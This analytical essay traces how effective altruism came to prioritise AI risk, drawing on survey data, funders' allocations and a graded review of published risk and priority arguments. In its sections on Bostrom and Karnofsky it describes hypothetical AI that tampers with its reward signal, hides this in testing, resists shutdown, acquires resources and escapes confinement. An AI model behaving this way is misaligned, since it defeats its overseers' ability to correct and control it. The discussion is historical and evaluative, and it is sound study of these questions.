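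The ratio of poverty's share to AI's share in the same year does not depend on which respondents are counted in the total. In 2015, people who put poverty first outnumbered those who put AI first by more than 3.9 to 1. In 2017 the ratio was 2.5 to 1 (601 people against 237). For 2019, the survey team said in a comment on Todd's *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (2020) that support for poverty was still more than 50 percent higher than support for AI, or over 1.5 to 1.

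The 2015 figure is the least reliable in this series. In the same comment, the survey team said that the format of the question before 2017 ruled out easy comparison with later years, yet its report on the 2020 survey compares ratings from 2015 onward. The direction of the early change is still fairly clear, since the share of respondents who thought AI should get no resources fell from around 16 percent in 2014 and 2015 to about 6 percent by 2017.

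How popular AI looks also depends on how one groups the causes. In 2019 the organisers added a question that required people to choose one of poverty, animal welfare, meta work, the long-term future and "other". The long-term future got 41 percent and poverty 32 percent, even though poverty was the most popular single cause in the same survey. Not everyone who chose the long-term future was an AI supporter. It was the choice of 85 percent of the people who had given AI top priority, but also of 46 percent of those who had given top priority to climate change.

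### People who changed their minds, and people who came and went

An average can move because members change their minds (conversion) or because different people are answering (turnover). Suppose that a movement has 100 members, of whom 60 rate AI 2 out of 5 and 40 rate it 4:

| | Rate AI 2 | Rate AI 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 2.8 |
| After 30 sceptics leave and 30 supporters join | 30 | 70 | 3.4 |
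| Or, after 20 sceptics convert and 50 new sceptics join | 90 | 60 | 2.8 |

In the middle row, the average rises by 0.6 although nobody has changed their mind. In the bottom row, a third of the original sceptics have converted, but the average is unchanged. We can't tell from the yearly averages which of these happened in the real movement, so we need data on individuals.

Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched 184 people who took the survey in both 2015 and 2017, using scrambled email addresses to keep them anonymous. Of these, 36 had come to see AI as a top or near-top priority and 7 had stopped seeing it that way, a net gain of 29. Other far-future causes had a net gain of 14 on the same measure. Poverty had a net loss of 8, with 17 people moving away from it and 9 toward it.

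The shift toward AI is too lopsided to be noise. If people who changed their views were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 7 would occur about once in 100,000 times, compared with about once in six for a split like poverty's. Poverty did clearly lose first place with many of these people, since 35 stopped ranking it as the top priority and only 11 started to. But at least 18 of those 35 still rated it near the top. The main change in this group was that people added AI to their serious priorities, often without dropping poverty.

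These 184 people are about 8 percent of the 2015 sample, and all of them were still interested enough to answer again two years later. The matched sample therefore excludes anyone who left because the growing attention to AI irritated them. It proves that some people converted, but it probably overstates how common conversion was among everyone in the movement in 2015.

Hurford and Barnett also compared veterans, who had learned about effective altruism by 2013, with newcomers. In the 2017 survey, about half of the veterans rated AI as a top or near-top priority. A smaller share of newcomers did, and newcomers were keener on reducing poverty. This fits a story that was common in the movement, that people join because of global poverty and come to favor AI as they learn more.

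But the same comparison in the 2015 survey gave the opposite result for poverty, with veterans keener on it than newcomers. Perhaps the veterans changed their minds between the two surveys, or the ones who cared most about poverty left. The people who joined after 2015 may also have been unusually interested in poverty, which would make the veterans look less interested. Hurford and Barnett concluded that the data were not entirely clear, and that veterans might have differed from newcomers from the start.

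In 2019 the organisers asked people directly whether the cause they prioritised had changed since they joined. Rethink Priorities found that 42 percent of the 1,944 who answered had switched. Of the switchers, 57 percent had started with global poverty and 11 percent with climate change. When they had to choose one broad area, 54 percent of the switchers now chose the long-term future, which includes catastrophic risks.

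Both percentages describe all the switchers, so the share of former poverty supporters who moved to long-term causes may differ from 54 percent. The long-term future was the most common choice among former poverty supporters too. AI was their most common single top priority, but well under half of them named it, and the rest were spread over many causes.

The 2019 answers also allow a rough estimate of how many respondents first preferred poverty. About 24 percent had switched away from it, and roughly another 27 percent chose it in 2019 and had never switched. So around half had started with poverty, compared with the 32 percent who preferred it by 2019. The estimate combines an open question about the past with a forced choice about the present, and people may misremember their earlier views. Still, the drop is far too large to be explained by a few people changing their minds.

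The yearly averages would have understated this change, because most people who joined around 2017 were interested in poverty. Their arrival moved the averages back toward poverty while existing members who changed their minds moved them toward AI, much as in the bottom row of the example above.

We can see that a substantial number of people changed their preferred cause, but there was also some turnover. In 2019, people whose interest in effective altruism had fallen over the previous year gave disagreement over causes as their second most common reason. The survey can't reach most of those who left altogether, so nobody knows how much of the shift they account for.

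### Why the most engaged members favoured AI

The 2019 survey was the first to include the engagement scale. Todd sorted respondents' top causes into long-term, near-term and meta. Among people at level 5, 48 percent chose a long-term cause and 24 percent a near-term one. For levels 4 and 5 combined, the figures were 43 and 33 percent. At level 3, the most popular causes were global poverty (30 percent) and climate change (20 percent).

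Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2020, when average ratings of long-term and meta causes rose with engagement and ratings of near-term causes fell. In 2019, members of Less Wrong were also about 20 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar non-members to choose the long-term future. People who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to do so (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 23).

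The gradient fits at least three explanations. Involved members may have adopted the view because those around them held it, as a sceptic might argue. They may instead have read more of the arguments and found them convincing. Or people who already worried about AI may have found more to do in the movement, while others lost interest.

The scale itself may produce part of the gradient, because it counts the movement's jobs, events and coaching as signs of engagement. Several commenters told Todd that people who weren't drawn to longtermism might now rate themselves lower, even if their donations and career plans hadn't changed. Todd tried to avoid this problem by looking at EA Forum readers and employees of effective altruist organisations. Both groups had preferences similar to those of people at level 5. Neither group fully avoids the problem, since a person who finds the Forum too focused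 on AI can stop reading it.

Comments on the same post show how hard it is to tell why someone changed causes. One commenter said they might look like a convert to longtermism but were agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of their own. They suspected that other people felt they had to appear longtermist to keep their access to the community. Another had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 but hadn't known how to act on it until much later, so their priorities appeared to change although their values had not. A survey would record both people as having moved toward long-term causes, even though only the first had deferred to others.

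The gradient rules out the explanation that leaders and organisations were following a wave of new members who wanted work on AI, because newer and less engaged people wanted it least. The pattern is also loose. Rethink Priorities could explain at most about 15 percent of the variation in people's choices from their memberships, engagement, diet and demographics together. Nearly a quarter of the most engaged still put a near-term cause first, so if there was pressure to conform, many people resisted it.

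To separate influence from argument, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years and record what they had read, whom they knew and what they thought before they became involved. Hurford and Barnett's matched sample couldn't separate the two, because the 2015 and 2017 surveys didn't measure engagement.

### What the leaders wanted

From 2016 the Centre for Effective Altruism invited senior people from the movement's organisations to a yearly meeting, the Leaders Forum. In August 2017 80,000 Hours surveyed the attendees. One respondent, who worked at an organisation between the animal and far-future causes, immediately questioned how well the group represented the movement's leaders. The 2018 and 2019 surveys divided the causes differently, so the answers don't show whether leaders' views changed between those years.

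In 2019 the survey's organisers asked 56 people what share of the movement's resources should go to each cause over the next five years, and 33 replied. Resources meant some fraction of Open Philanthropy's money, gifts from other large donors, and the work and influence of the roughly 1,000 most engaged people. On average, respondents gave 54 percent to long-term causes (including roughly 30 percent to AI), 24 percent to near-term causes and 20 percent to meta work.

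The 2020 meeting had a new name, the Coordination Forum, and a narrower purpose. 80,000 Hours published a summary of the attendees' ideal allocation beside its own estimate of where money and labour were then going:

| Cause | Leaders' ideal share | Estimated share at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 28% | 13% |
| Meta work, including research on priorities | 23% | 17% |
| Global poverty | 9% | 30% |
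| Biosecurity | 9% | 8% |
| Broad longtermist work, such as better institutions | 9% | 1% |
| Animal welfare | 8% | 12% |

The estimate of 13 percent combines funding with labour by valuing a year of an engaged person's work at $100,000, a figure that 80,000 Hours said could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Such an error would hardly matter for AI, which had about 10 percent of the money and 18 percent of the labour, because its combined share must fall between the two. The share would be 10 percent at $10,000 a year and 17 percent at $1 million. On any of these figures, the leaders wanted considerably more for AI than it was getting.

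Global poverty had 44 percent of the money but only 6 percent of the labour, so its estimated share would fall to about 11 percent if a year of work were valued at $1 million. The leaders' ideal of 9 percent would then be almost the same as the existing share, but at the lower values of labour it would mean a very large cut.

### Whether the leaders were a fair sample

Critics objected that the organisers had picked people who already favoured long-term causes. The 2019 respondents included six people from Open Philanthropy, four from the Future of Humanity Institute, one from Animal Charity Evaluators and one from the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. One critic estimated from the list that about half of the respondents were in London and 30 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area, and noted that groups focused on global poverty were largely absent. A member of Rethink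 Charity, which ran the EA Survey, said the organisers had invited the charity in earlier years but not in 2019.

Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism accepted much of this. They agreed the event leaned toward longtermism, said the name "Leaders Forum" was probably a mistake, and regretted presenting the results in a way that suggested "EA leaders think X". They explained that they had invited people who tried to shape the direction of the whole movement. The head of a malaria charity, for instance, might have little interest in most of the sessions. People from some of the groups on the critics' list had been invited but didn't reply to the survey.

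The objection applies even more strongly to the 2020 figures, because 80,000 Hours said that the 2020 meeting had a higher proportion of staff from longtermist organisations. The results were very close to those of 2019, but two similarly selected groups would tend to agree anyway.

Todd replied instead that the leaders' views matched those of the movement's core. He compared the leaders' 54 percent for long-term causes with the 48 percent of level 5 respondents who put such a cause first. Both groups gave 24 percent to near-term causes. He estimated that there were about 1,000 people at level 5, compared with some 30 at the forum, so the leaders weren't an isolated clique. He thought the real divide was between the core and people who were new or moderately involved.

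The two questions differ, as Todd acknowledged. A leader who thinks AI is by far the best cause may still give it only 30 percent of the resources, because the field can't use more or because a large movement should support several causes. If the survey asked for a single top cause, that leader's whole answer would count toward AI. The two groups could therefore differ substantially in how strongly they favoured long-term work, even though the figures, 54 and 48 percent, are close.

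A commenter raised a more serious objection, telling him that the core's agreement with the leaders was nothing to celebrate if it came about because people who disagreed had left. Another commenter replied that they knew many more people who had adopted longtermism than people who had left because of it, though they weren't sure this held for the whole community. The surveys confirm that many people changed their views, but they can't be used to count those who left.

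Todd was defending the leaders' priorities as of 2020. He conceded in a footnote that the leaders' earlier priorities might have shifted the core's views, and that the two groups might once have disagreed. This concession matters to the charge that commitment came before justification, because agreement in 2019 can't show that members had endorsed the move into AI when Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours made it in 2015 and 2016. The 2015 survey suggests that most had not, since fewer than one in ten put AI first.

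An attendee list weighted toward Open Philanthropy is a bad guide to what the average effective altruist thought, but a fairly good guide to the views of people who could direct large sums of money.

### After 2020

AI's popularity kept growing. About 3,000 people rated causes in the 2022 survey, and global poverty and AI had the highest average ratings, with biosecurity close behind. Among respondents at engagement levels 4 and 5, AI was now first and poverty had fallen behind biosecurity.

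By 2024 AI had caught up with poverty in the whole sample of around 1,850. Each was a top or near-top priority for about 70 percent of respondents. AI was the top priority for 35 percent and poverty for 30 percent, whereas in 2015 poverty had led by more than 3.9 to 1.

Members still wanted a more even split than the leaders had. In a supplementary survey from December 2023 to January 2024, about 600 people said how they would divide the movement's resources. On average they gave 23 percent to AI and 30 percent to global health and development. In 2020 the leaders' ideal share for AI was only a little higher, at 28 percent, but their ideal share for global poverty was less than a third of the respondents'.

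The later rise in ratings of AI as a cause doesn't seem to come from growing belief in longtermism. Between 2022 and 2024, those ratings went up while agreement that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Many people now expect powerful AI within years, so they can worry about it without caring about distant generations.

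Events outside the movement probably contributed too. The organisers kept the 2022 survey open until the end of December, according to *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, so some people answered after FTX had collapsed and ChatGPT had appeared. Everyone who took part in 2024 answered after both events. The number of people rating causes also fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2024, and those who stopped answering may have differed from those who stayed.

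## Which arguments were public, and when

In 2015, effective altruists could read a full-length book on why advanced AI might be catastrophic, but almost nothing had been published on why the next dollar should go to AI safety instead of malaria. Arguments for that claim appeared in 2016 but left out important steps. Most of the risk arguments written for modern machine learning came in 2019 or later.

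### A checklist for written justification

Five questions make it easier to grade a text as a written justification:

1. Does the author state each premise and support it?
2. Does the author give a probability of catastrophe? A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive earns partial credit.
3. Does the argument fit machine learning as people practised it at the time, when engineers trained systems on data or rewards instead of writing out their goals?
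4. Does the author compare AI with causes outside existential risk, such as global health? A comparison with only a few other problems earns partial credit.
5. Does the author answer specific objections?

A text has to pass the first test to count as a written justification, and also the fourth to justify putting AI ahead of other causes. The other three measure quality. For example, a critic can examine an argument without probabilities, but can't use it to work out how much money AI should get.

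### Risk arguments before *Superintelligence*

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. *Timeline of AI safety* dates Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* to June 2001 and Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips to 2003. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed similar risks in a 2004 book, apparently without relying on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, and Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on AI to the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. But Yudkowsky's full case was spread over many essays and blog posts, so critics had to piece it together before they could test it.

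In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in numbered premises, and he later replied to commentators. He focused more on whether machines would far surpass people than on how likely a disaster was. In 2012, Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013), and Anna Salamon published a shorter survey, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which also covered the dangers.

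People could accept that AI was risky without concluding that they should fund work on it. In a June 2010 GiveWell post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

In May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky objected to the institute's assumption that an advanced AI would be an agent, which works out the action that best serves its goal and then carries it out. He argued that it could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He also thought that even if 100 leading experts had checked an AI's goals and found them safe, switching it on would end in disaster more than 90 percent of the time, because nobody could have tested the underlying theory by experiment.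 In this second objection, he accepted that AI could be extremely dangerous but disputed the institute's plan for making it safe.

Karnofsky also complained that the institute's case was too vague to rebut. Supporters had sent him to Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper for the clearest statement of the basics, but it assumed that AI would be an agent. Muehlhauser, who headed the institute, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had no answer in the institute's "clear argumentative writing". So in 2012 the main organisation in the field had not yet properly published parts of its case, and its head accepted this.

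An argument for giving AI priority circulated in conversation. According to Karnofsky, people often told him that the stakes were so high that "even an infinitesimal chance" of the institute being right would justify a donation. He rejected this, as did prominent members of the institute, who wanted support only if their arguments and organisation were strong. Bostrom published an argument in 2003 that reducing existential risk should come before other ways of doing good, but it wasn't specific to AI.

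### What *Superintelligence* argued and left out

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Brundage (2015) reviewed it in a journal article, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, and called it by far the best work on the subject to date. He noted that earlier writing had mostly appeared in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books.

A seminar outline, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, separates the book's central argument into premises. Bostrom argues that machines far more intelligent than people are a serious possibility this century, because several technical routes lead to them and intelligent systems can help to improve themselves. Such a machine could gain control of the Earth's resources. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a very capable machine's goals need not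 match people's. Machines with very different final goals would still share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources (the instrumental convergence thesis). A machine with a badly chosen goal might therefore take resources that people need to survive. Bostrom thought such a machine would probably escape any attempt to confine it, so its designers would have to get its goals right in advance.

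The takeover premise depends partly on speed, since a slow improvement would give rivals and regulators time to react. Bostrom modelled this with a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort put into improving it ÷ difficulty of improving it

If human developers put in constant effort and the difficulty of improving the system stays the same, it improves at a steady rate. If the system becomes good enough to do most of the research itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, and improvement becomes exponential. But if the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and improvement stays steady. A rapid takeover therefore depends on how quickly the difficulty rises, which nobody had measured.

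Early critics challenged this part of the book. Brundage cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology strongly speeds its progress, which casts doubt on the role of effort in the relation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that exponentially growing complexity might form a wall, meaning that the difficulty rises steeply. Robin Hanson thought intelligence was a collection of many separate skills, so one project could not improve it much faster than the rest of the world. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown an intelligence explosion was worth researching but had not settled whether one would happen.

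Bostrom gave survey evidence about when human-level AI might arrive, but no probability that it would cause a catastrophe. He discussed training systems through rewards, but many of his best-known examples involve a programmer giving a finished machine a simple goal. The book also offered few concrete proposals. Brundage pointed out that Bostrom wanted society to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but gave little guidance on which ones or how to do it. Bostrom argued for the risk in detail, but he called steering AI toward a good outcome the "essential task of our age" without comparing it with any other task a donor could support.

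### Open Philanthropy's 2015 report

On 11 August 2015 Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, published *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the results of what it called a "shallow investigation". Staff recommended *Superintelligence* as the most detailed argument for one particular risk, without endorsing all of it, and added reasons of their own. Humans came to dominate other species through what may have been a fairly small gain in intelligence, so a further gain could matter as much. Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because it does a limited job in known conditions, but an AI might work across a huge range of tasks and change quickly as it learned. Staff also thought that governments or terrorists might misuse advanced AI, and that this risk could be as important as losing control of it.

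In the report, staff wrote that they did not know when such systems would arrive or how quickly they would pass human ability. They thought narrower AI or non-agent tools might come first and change the problem, and that a badly designed agent might tamper with its own reward signal instead of seizing resources. They still concluded that plausible risks with extremely large stakes were worth preparing for.

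Much of the support for these claims was missing. In footnotes, staff described their points about human evolution as impressions and said they had not documented the factual claims involved. In other notes, they wrote that their reasoning "cannot be easily summarized" and came partly from informal conversations. They had not vetted the survey result they used for timing, in which many researchers gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years. A copy of the overview on GiveWell's site, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, includes a warning that it had not been checked in the way GiveWell's standard recommendations are.

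One inference in the report is weak because Open Philanthropy counted the same evidence in favor of the cause however it was interpreted. Many AI researchers had signed an open letter in early 2015 calling for research to keep AI beneficial, but it was unclear whether they were worried about losing control of it. Open Philanthropy took their worry, if they had it, as a reason for concern. If they weren't worried, it took their signing without public comment as a sign that experts had failed to think about the problem, which was also a reason to prepare.

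The report says even less about whether AI should take priority over other causes. It argued that money could help because it seemed "intuitively plausible" that success on some research problems could reduce risk, and because researchers had asked the Future of Life Institute for nearly $100 million. Staff admitted that early work might prove redundant once the risks were closer and easier to understand. They planned to compare misuse of AI with loss of control but did not compare AI with other causes.

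### Karnofsky's case for priority in 2016

Karnofsky published two linked posts on 6 May 2016. The one on timing, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of this within 20 years at at least 10 percent. He was only fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, but highly confident that it would support at least 1 percent.

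Karnofsky gave surveys limited weight. In the one he found most useful, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2024, but he suspected that most answers were off the cuff. He relied more on technical advisers, who had been listing the types of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. They found no problem that clearly needed many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. Their list was not public, and he told readers not to expect a highly convincing argument because his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations". Outsiders could check his view only by becoming experts or finding advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his.

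In the companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares the 2015 report's title, Karnofsky argued for making the cause a priority, using Open Philanthropy's three criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He thought the stakes were higher than in any US policy cause the funder had considered, by more than enough to make up for there being only a 10 percent chance that the issue would matter within 20 years. He considered the field neglected because few people working on the risks had experience in mainstream machine learning. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, but he had come to believe that researchers could already work on useful problems.

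He described one of these in detail. An AI trained to collect rewards might learn to alter its own reward sensor so that it always reported the maximum, and then avoid being switched off. It might discover how to do this only after gaining access to enough of the real world, so it could appear safe in testing. This example fits the systems of 2016 better than the paperclip story, since it starts from training by reward and from a program DeepMind had already built to play Atari games.

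A complete argument for prioritizing AI risk would need at least three numbers: the chance that transformative AI arrives, the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and the share of that risk a grant would remove. Karnofsky gave only the first, which he put at 10 percent. He wrote that catastrophic accidents did not seem highly likely overall and that their importance was debatable. If transformative AI had a 1 to 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a large grant removed 0.1 to 1 percent of that risk, the grant's chance of preventing a catastrophe would be between one in a million and one in 5,000. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom, enough to change how AI compares with many other causes.

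The comparisons in the two posts are also narrow. Karnofsky compared AI with US policy and, in the timing post, with other developments that could transform the world, such as cheap clean energy. He thought most of these, apart from pandemics, were not much more likely than transformative AI over 20 years. He did not show that AI grants would do more good than bednets or campaigns for farm animals.

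However, he was arguing for a more limited commitment than the later grants might suggest. He was mainly "betting" senior staff time, because he was unsure of finding very large grants that year, and he promised a formal review after about a year. He also warned that his advisers and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber". To counter this, his team asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but several prominent researchers they thought might be sceptical declined to talk.

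In September, Karnofsky (2016) described his move from sceptic to advocate in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. The full account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, identifies the reception of *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic influence on his view. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss it. When they did neither, he stopped believing that experts had a strong rebuttal they hadn't bothered to publish. He also lost confidence in his tool objection, partly because training by reward seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. The account explains why he trusted the risk argument more but adds few new premises to it.

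*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, supplied some of the missing technical detail in June 2016. At least three of the six had been advising Open Philanthropy. The six described five ways a trained system could cause accidents, with examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody penalised it for that. They gave machine-learning researchers problems to work on but deliberately avoided relying on extreme scenarios, so the paper supports the claim that useful research was possible but contains little about the chance of catastrophe.

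Karnofsky's May 2016 post remained Open Philanthropy's public case. Open Philanthropy published in-depth write-ups of most of its grants until September 2016, when it stopped doing so by default, six months before the OpenAI grant. Its overview of AI governance grants, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, still referred readers to Karnofsky's post for the organization's reasons.

### What the texts of 2018 to 2021 added

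Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (March 2019) presents a risk argument that does not require a single system to leap ahead of all others. In June 2019, Evan Hubinger and co-authors described how a trained system could acquire a goal different from the one its designers trained it for. In October, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, published *Human Compatible*, a book that makes a risk argument and replies to many common objections.

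Texts published in 2020 and 2021 included more numerical estimates. In *The Precipice* (March 2020), a book about existential risk, Toby Ord gave AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, alongside estimates for pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (September 2020) reworked the argument for AI risk to apply to trained systems. Ajeya Cotra's draft report, from the same month, forecast AI timelines using a model that outsiders could inspect, whereas Karnofsky had relied on private conversations for that question. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI (April 2021) assigned a probability to each of the six premises in its risk argument, which multiply to about 5 percent by 2070.

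### Risk arguments came before priority arguments

Applied to these texts, the checklist gives the following grades:

| Date | Text | Type | Premises | Probability | Fits machine learning | Other causes | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2009 | Yudkowsky's essays | Risk | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| 2010 | Chalmers | Risk | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Risk | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
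| July 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Risk | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy, cause report | Risk | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| 2016–2017 | 80,000 Hours, ranking and profile | Priority | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky, two posts | Priority | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems* | Technical | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
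| September 2016 | Karnofsky, changes of mind | Personal account | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| March 2019 | Christiano | Risk | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| June 2019 | Hubinger and co-authors | Risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| October 2019 | Russell | Risk | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| March 2020 | Ord | Risk, part priority | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| September 2020 | Ngo | Risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
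| September 2020 | Cotra | Timing | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| April 2021 | Carlsmith | Risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

A full argument for AI risk was public from July 2014. The date is 2010 if an argument that machines will far surpass people is enough, and 2019 or 2020 if the argument must fit modern machine learning.

By the lenient standard, priority arguments start in the spring of 2016. 80,000 Hours compared AI with other causes but did not defend its most important numbers. Karnofsky explained more of his reasoning but compared AI with few alternatives. By the strict standard, no text in the table justifies putting AI ahead of other causes, through the end of 2021. Among the later texts, Ord's comes closest, but it mostly compares AI with other existential risks.

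The grades are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by one step. For instance, raising the premises grade of 80,000 Hours' profile to "yes" would mean the movement had a written priority argument by 2017. No single one-step change would put that argument any earlier, because no text before 2016 gets even partial credit for comparing AI with other causes.

### When critics put their objections in writing

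The first test also applies to criticisms, since a supporter can only answer an objection that the critic has explained.

| Date | Critic | Argument disputed | Step disputed | Premises stated and supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Karnofsky | Priority of one charity | Advanced AI will be an agent, and theory can make it safe | Yes |
| July 2014 | Hanson | Risk | One project can outrun all the others | Partly |
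| October 2014 | Grace | Risk | More effort brings much faster progress | Partly |
| January 2015 | Bengio | Risk | More computing power brings vastly greater intelligence | Partly |
| August 2015 | Matthews | Priority | A tiny chance of success can justify a donation | Partly |
| February 2018 | Christiano | Risk | AI will improve in a sudden jump | Yes |
| Late 2018 | Garfinkel | Both | A very important technology offers lasting influence over the future | Yes |
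| January 2019 | Drexler | Risk | Advanced AI will be a single agent and not a set of services | Yes |

The early critics of *Superintelligence* mostly wrote short posts or gave brief comments to journalists. Matthews's article in Vox was the main early attack on the priority argument. He objected that with enough future lives at stake, someone could justify almost any spending on AI by making up a small probability. The objection works against the argument Karnofsky had heard from MIRI's supporters, but it is weaker against his own 2016 case, which he based on a chance of at least 10 percent that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years.

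In 2015 staff at Open Philanthropy looked for sophisticated arguments that the risks from AI weren't worth preparing for, and wrote to senior computer scientists to ask for them. They took a discussion of *Superintelligence* on the website Edge as representative, and found it largely unconvincing. They thought many participants attacked the idea of a conscious, hostile machine instead of one that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. The most detailed criticisms of the risk arguments came in 2018 and 2019 from Christiano, Garfinkel and Eric Drexler, all of whom thought AI safety deserved serious work.

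The written record probably understates how much criticism there was. Karnofsky's 25 conversations with researchers were confidential, so the public can't read the objections of those who were highly sceptical. His team published a general summary of what it heard, but readers can't judge from it whether the sceptics had good arguments.

### How much people were writing

*Timeline of AI safety* lists twelve publications about advanced AI and its risks from 1950 to 1999, about one every four years, and nine from 2000 to October 2008, about one a year. The real increase was probably larger, because the compilers tried to be comprehensive for the period before 2000 and were more selective afterwards.

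The literature on AI catastrophe was small when Open Philanthropy entered the field. Its 2015 reading list on the risks themselves consisted of *Superintelligence*, two informal blog posts that largely summarised the book, and the Edge discussion of it. At the end of 2018, Garfinkel still found very little writing on existential accidents.

Technical writing grew much faster. By 2016 there was enough of it for an annual research review on Less Wrong, and a regular newsletter and a dedicated website, the Alignment Forum, followed in 2018. But researchers writing technical papers usually assume that the problem matters, so the number of papers is a better measure of how much research was under way than of how well anyone had justified paying for it.

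## What funders, advisers and critics said about their reasons

A publication date shows when outsiders could first check an argument, but people may have believed it long before then. Most of the evidence about those earlier reasons comes from what funders, advisers and critics have said. Their recollections are weaker evidence than what they said at the time, and an admission that embarrasses the speaker deserves more trust than a defence.

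### Garfinkel's 2018 talk

Ben Garfinkel worked on AI governance, so he had a professional interest in the field he was criticising. In his London talk, he accepted that the long-run future matters most and that AI will probably change it a great deal. He denied that this was enough to make AI a priority, since a technology can be important without anyone being able to steer its effects. He then considered three more specific worries: that AI might cause a war or a collapse, that it might make some institution or set of values permanent, and that a powerful system might do serious damage its designers never intended.

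He found the worry about war plausible but barely researched, and noted that even a mid-sized war might not affect the distant future. He doubted that anyone would soon make irreversible decisions about AI. The literature on accidents was the largest, but it consisted mostly of *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and most of it was written before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, came to dominate AI.

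Those texts typically describe a single system that suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else. Researchers then give it a simple goal, which it pursues too literally. Garfinkel pointed out that machine learning roughly reverses this order, because developers choose a goal or a form of feedback first and the system becomes more capable as it trains. Systems also learn behaviour that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, so he didn't see why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn.

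One commenter thought the critic had misread the texts. The commenter said that the sudden jump comes from an AI improving itself, which already requires a goal, and that the stories about typing in a command only illustrate other points. The commenter added that it hardly matters whether the goal or the jump comes first, because an accident is possible either way. Another reader asked why, in that case, people usually presented the difficulty of communicating human values as a key part of the argument. If supporters disagree about which premises an argument needs, readers can't easily tell whether a critic has refuted it.

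Garfinkel also found very little detailed criticism. He had the impression that many AI researchers, perhaps most, found short versions of the argument implausible but never wrote down why. People outside the field might have kept quiet for fear of sounding ignorant. The lack of published objections was therefore poor evidence that the argument had survived scrutiny.

He still thought AI was "probably or possibly" the most promising area, largely because so few people worked on it. He saw no decisive argument for any cause as a way to improve the long-run future, although one could at least roughly estimate the minimum danger from nuclear war and pandemics. His doubts are more credible than his optimism because the doubts went against his professional interest.

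### The interview and the discussion in 2020

80,000 Hours released its interview with Garfinkel in July 2020, about a year after recording it. In its notes, 80,000 Hours (2020), which had recommended careers in AI, acknowledged that arguments for working on AI had motivated millions of dollars in donations and many career changes. If the published arguments moved that many people, unpublished ones can't fully explain the shift.

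Garfinkel compared the classic case to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The theorem might still be true, and someone might repair the proof, but he thought nobody should treat the matter as settled. He was more sympathetic to some newer arguments, but many of these amounted to a couple of blog posts from the previous year. He told Lempel and colleagues that he would not have felt comfortable advocating millions of dollars in funding or large numbers of career changes if the whole case had depended on those posts.

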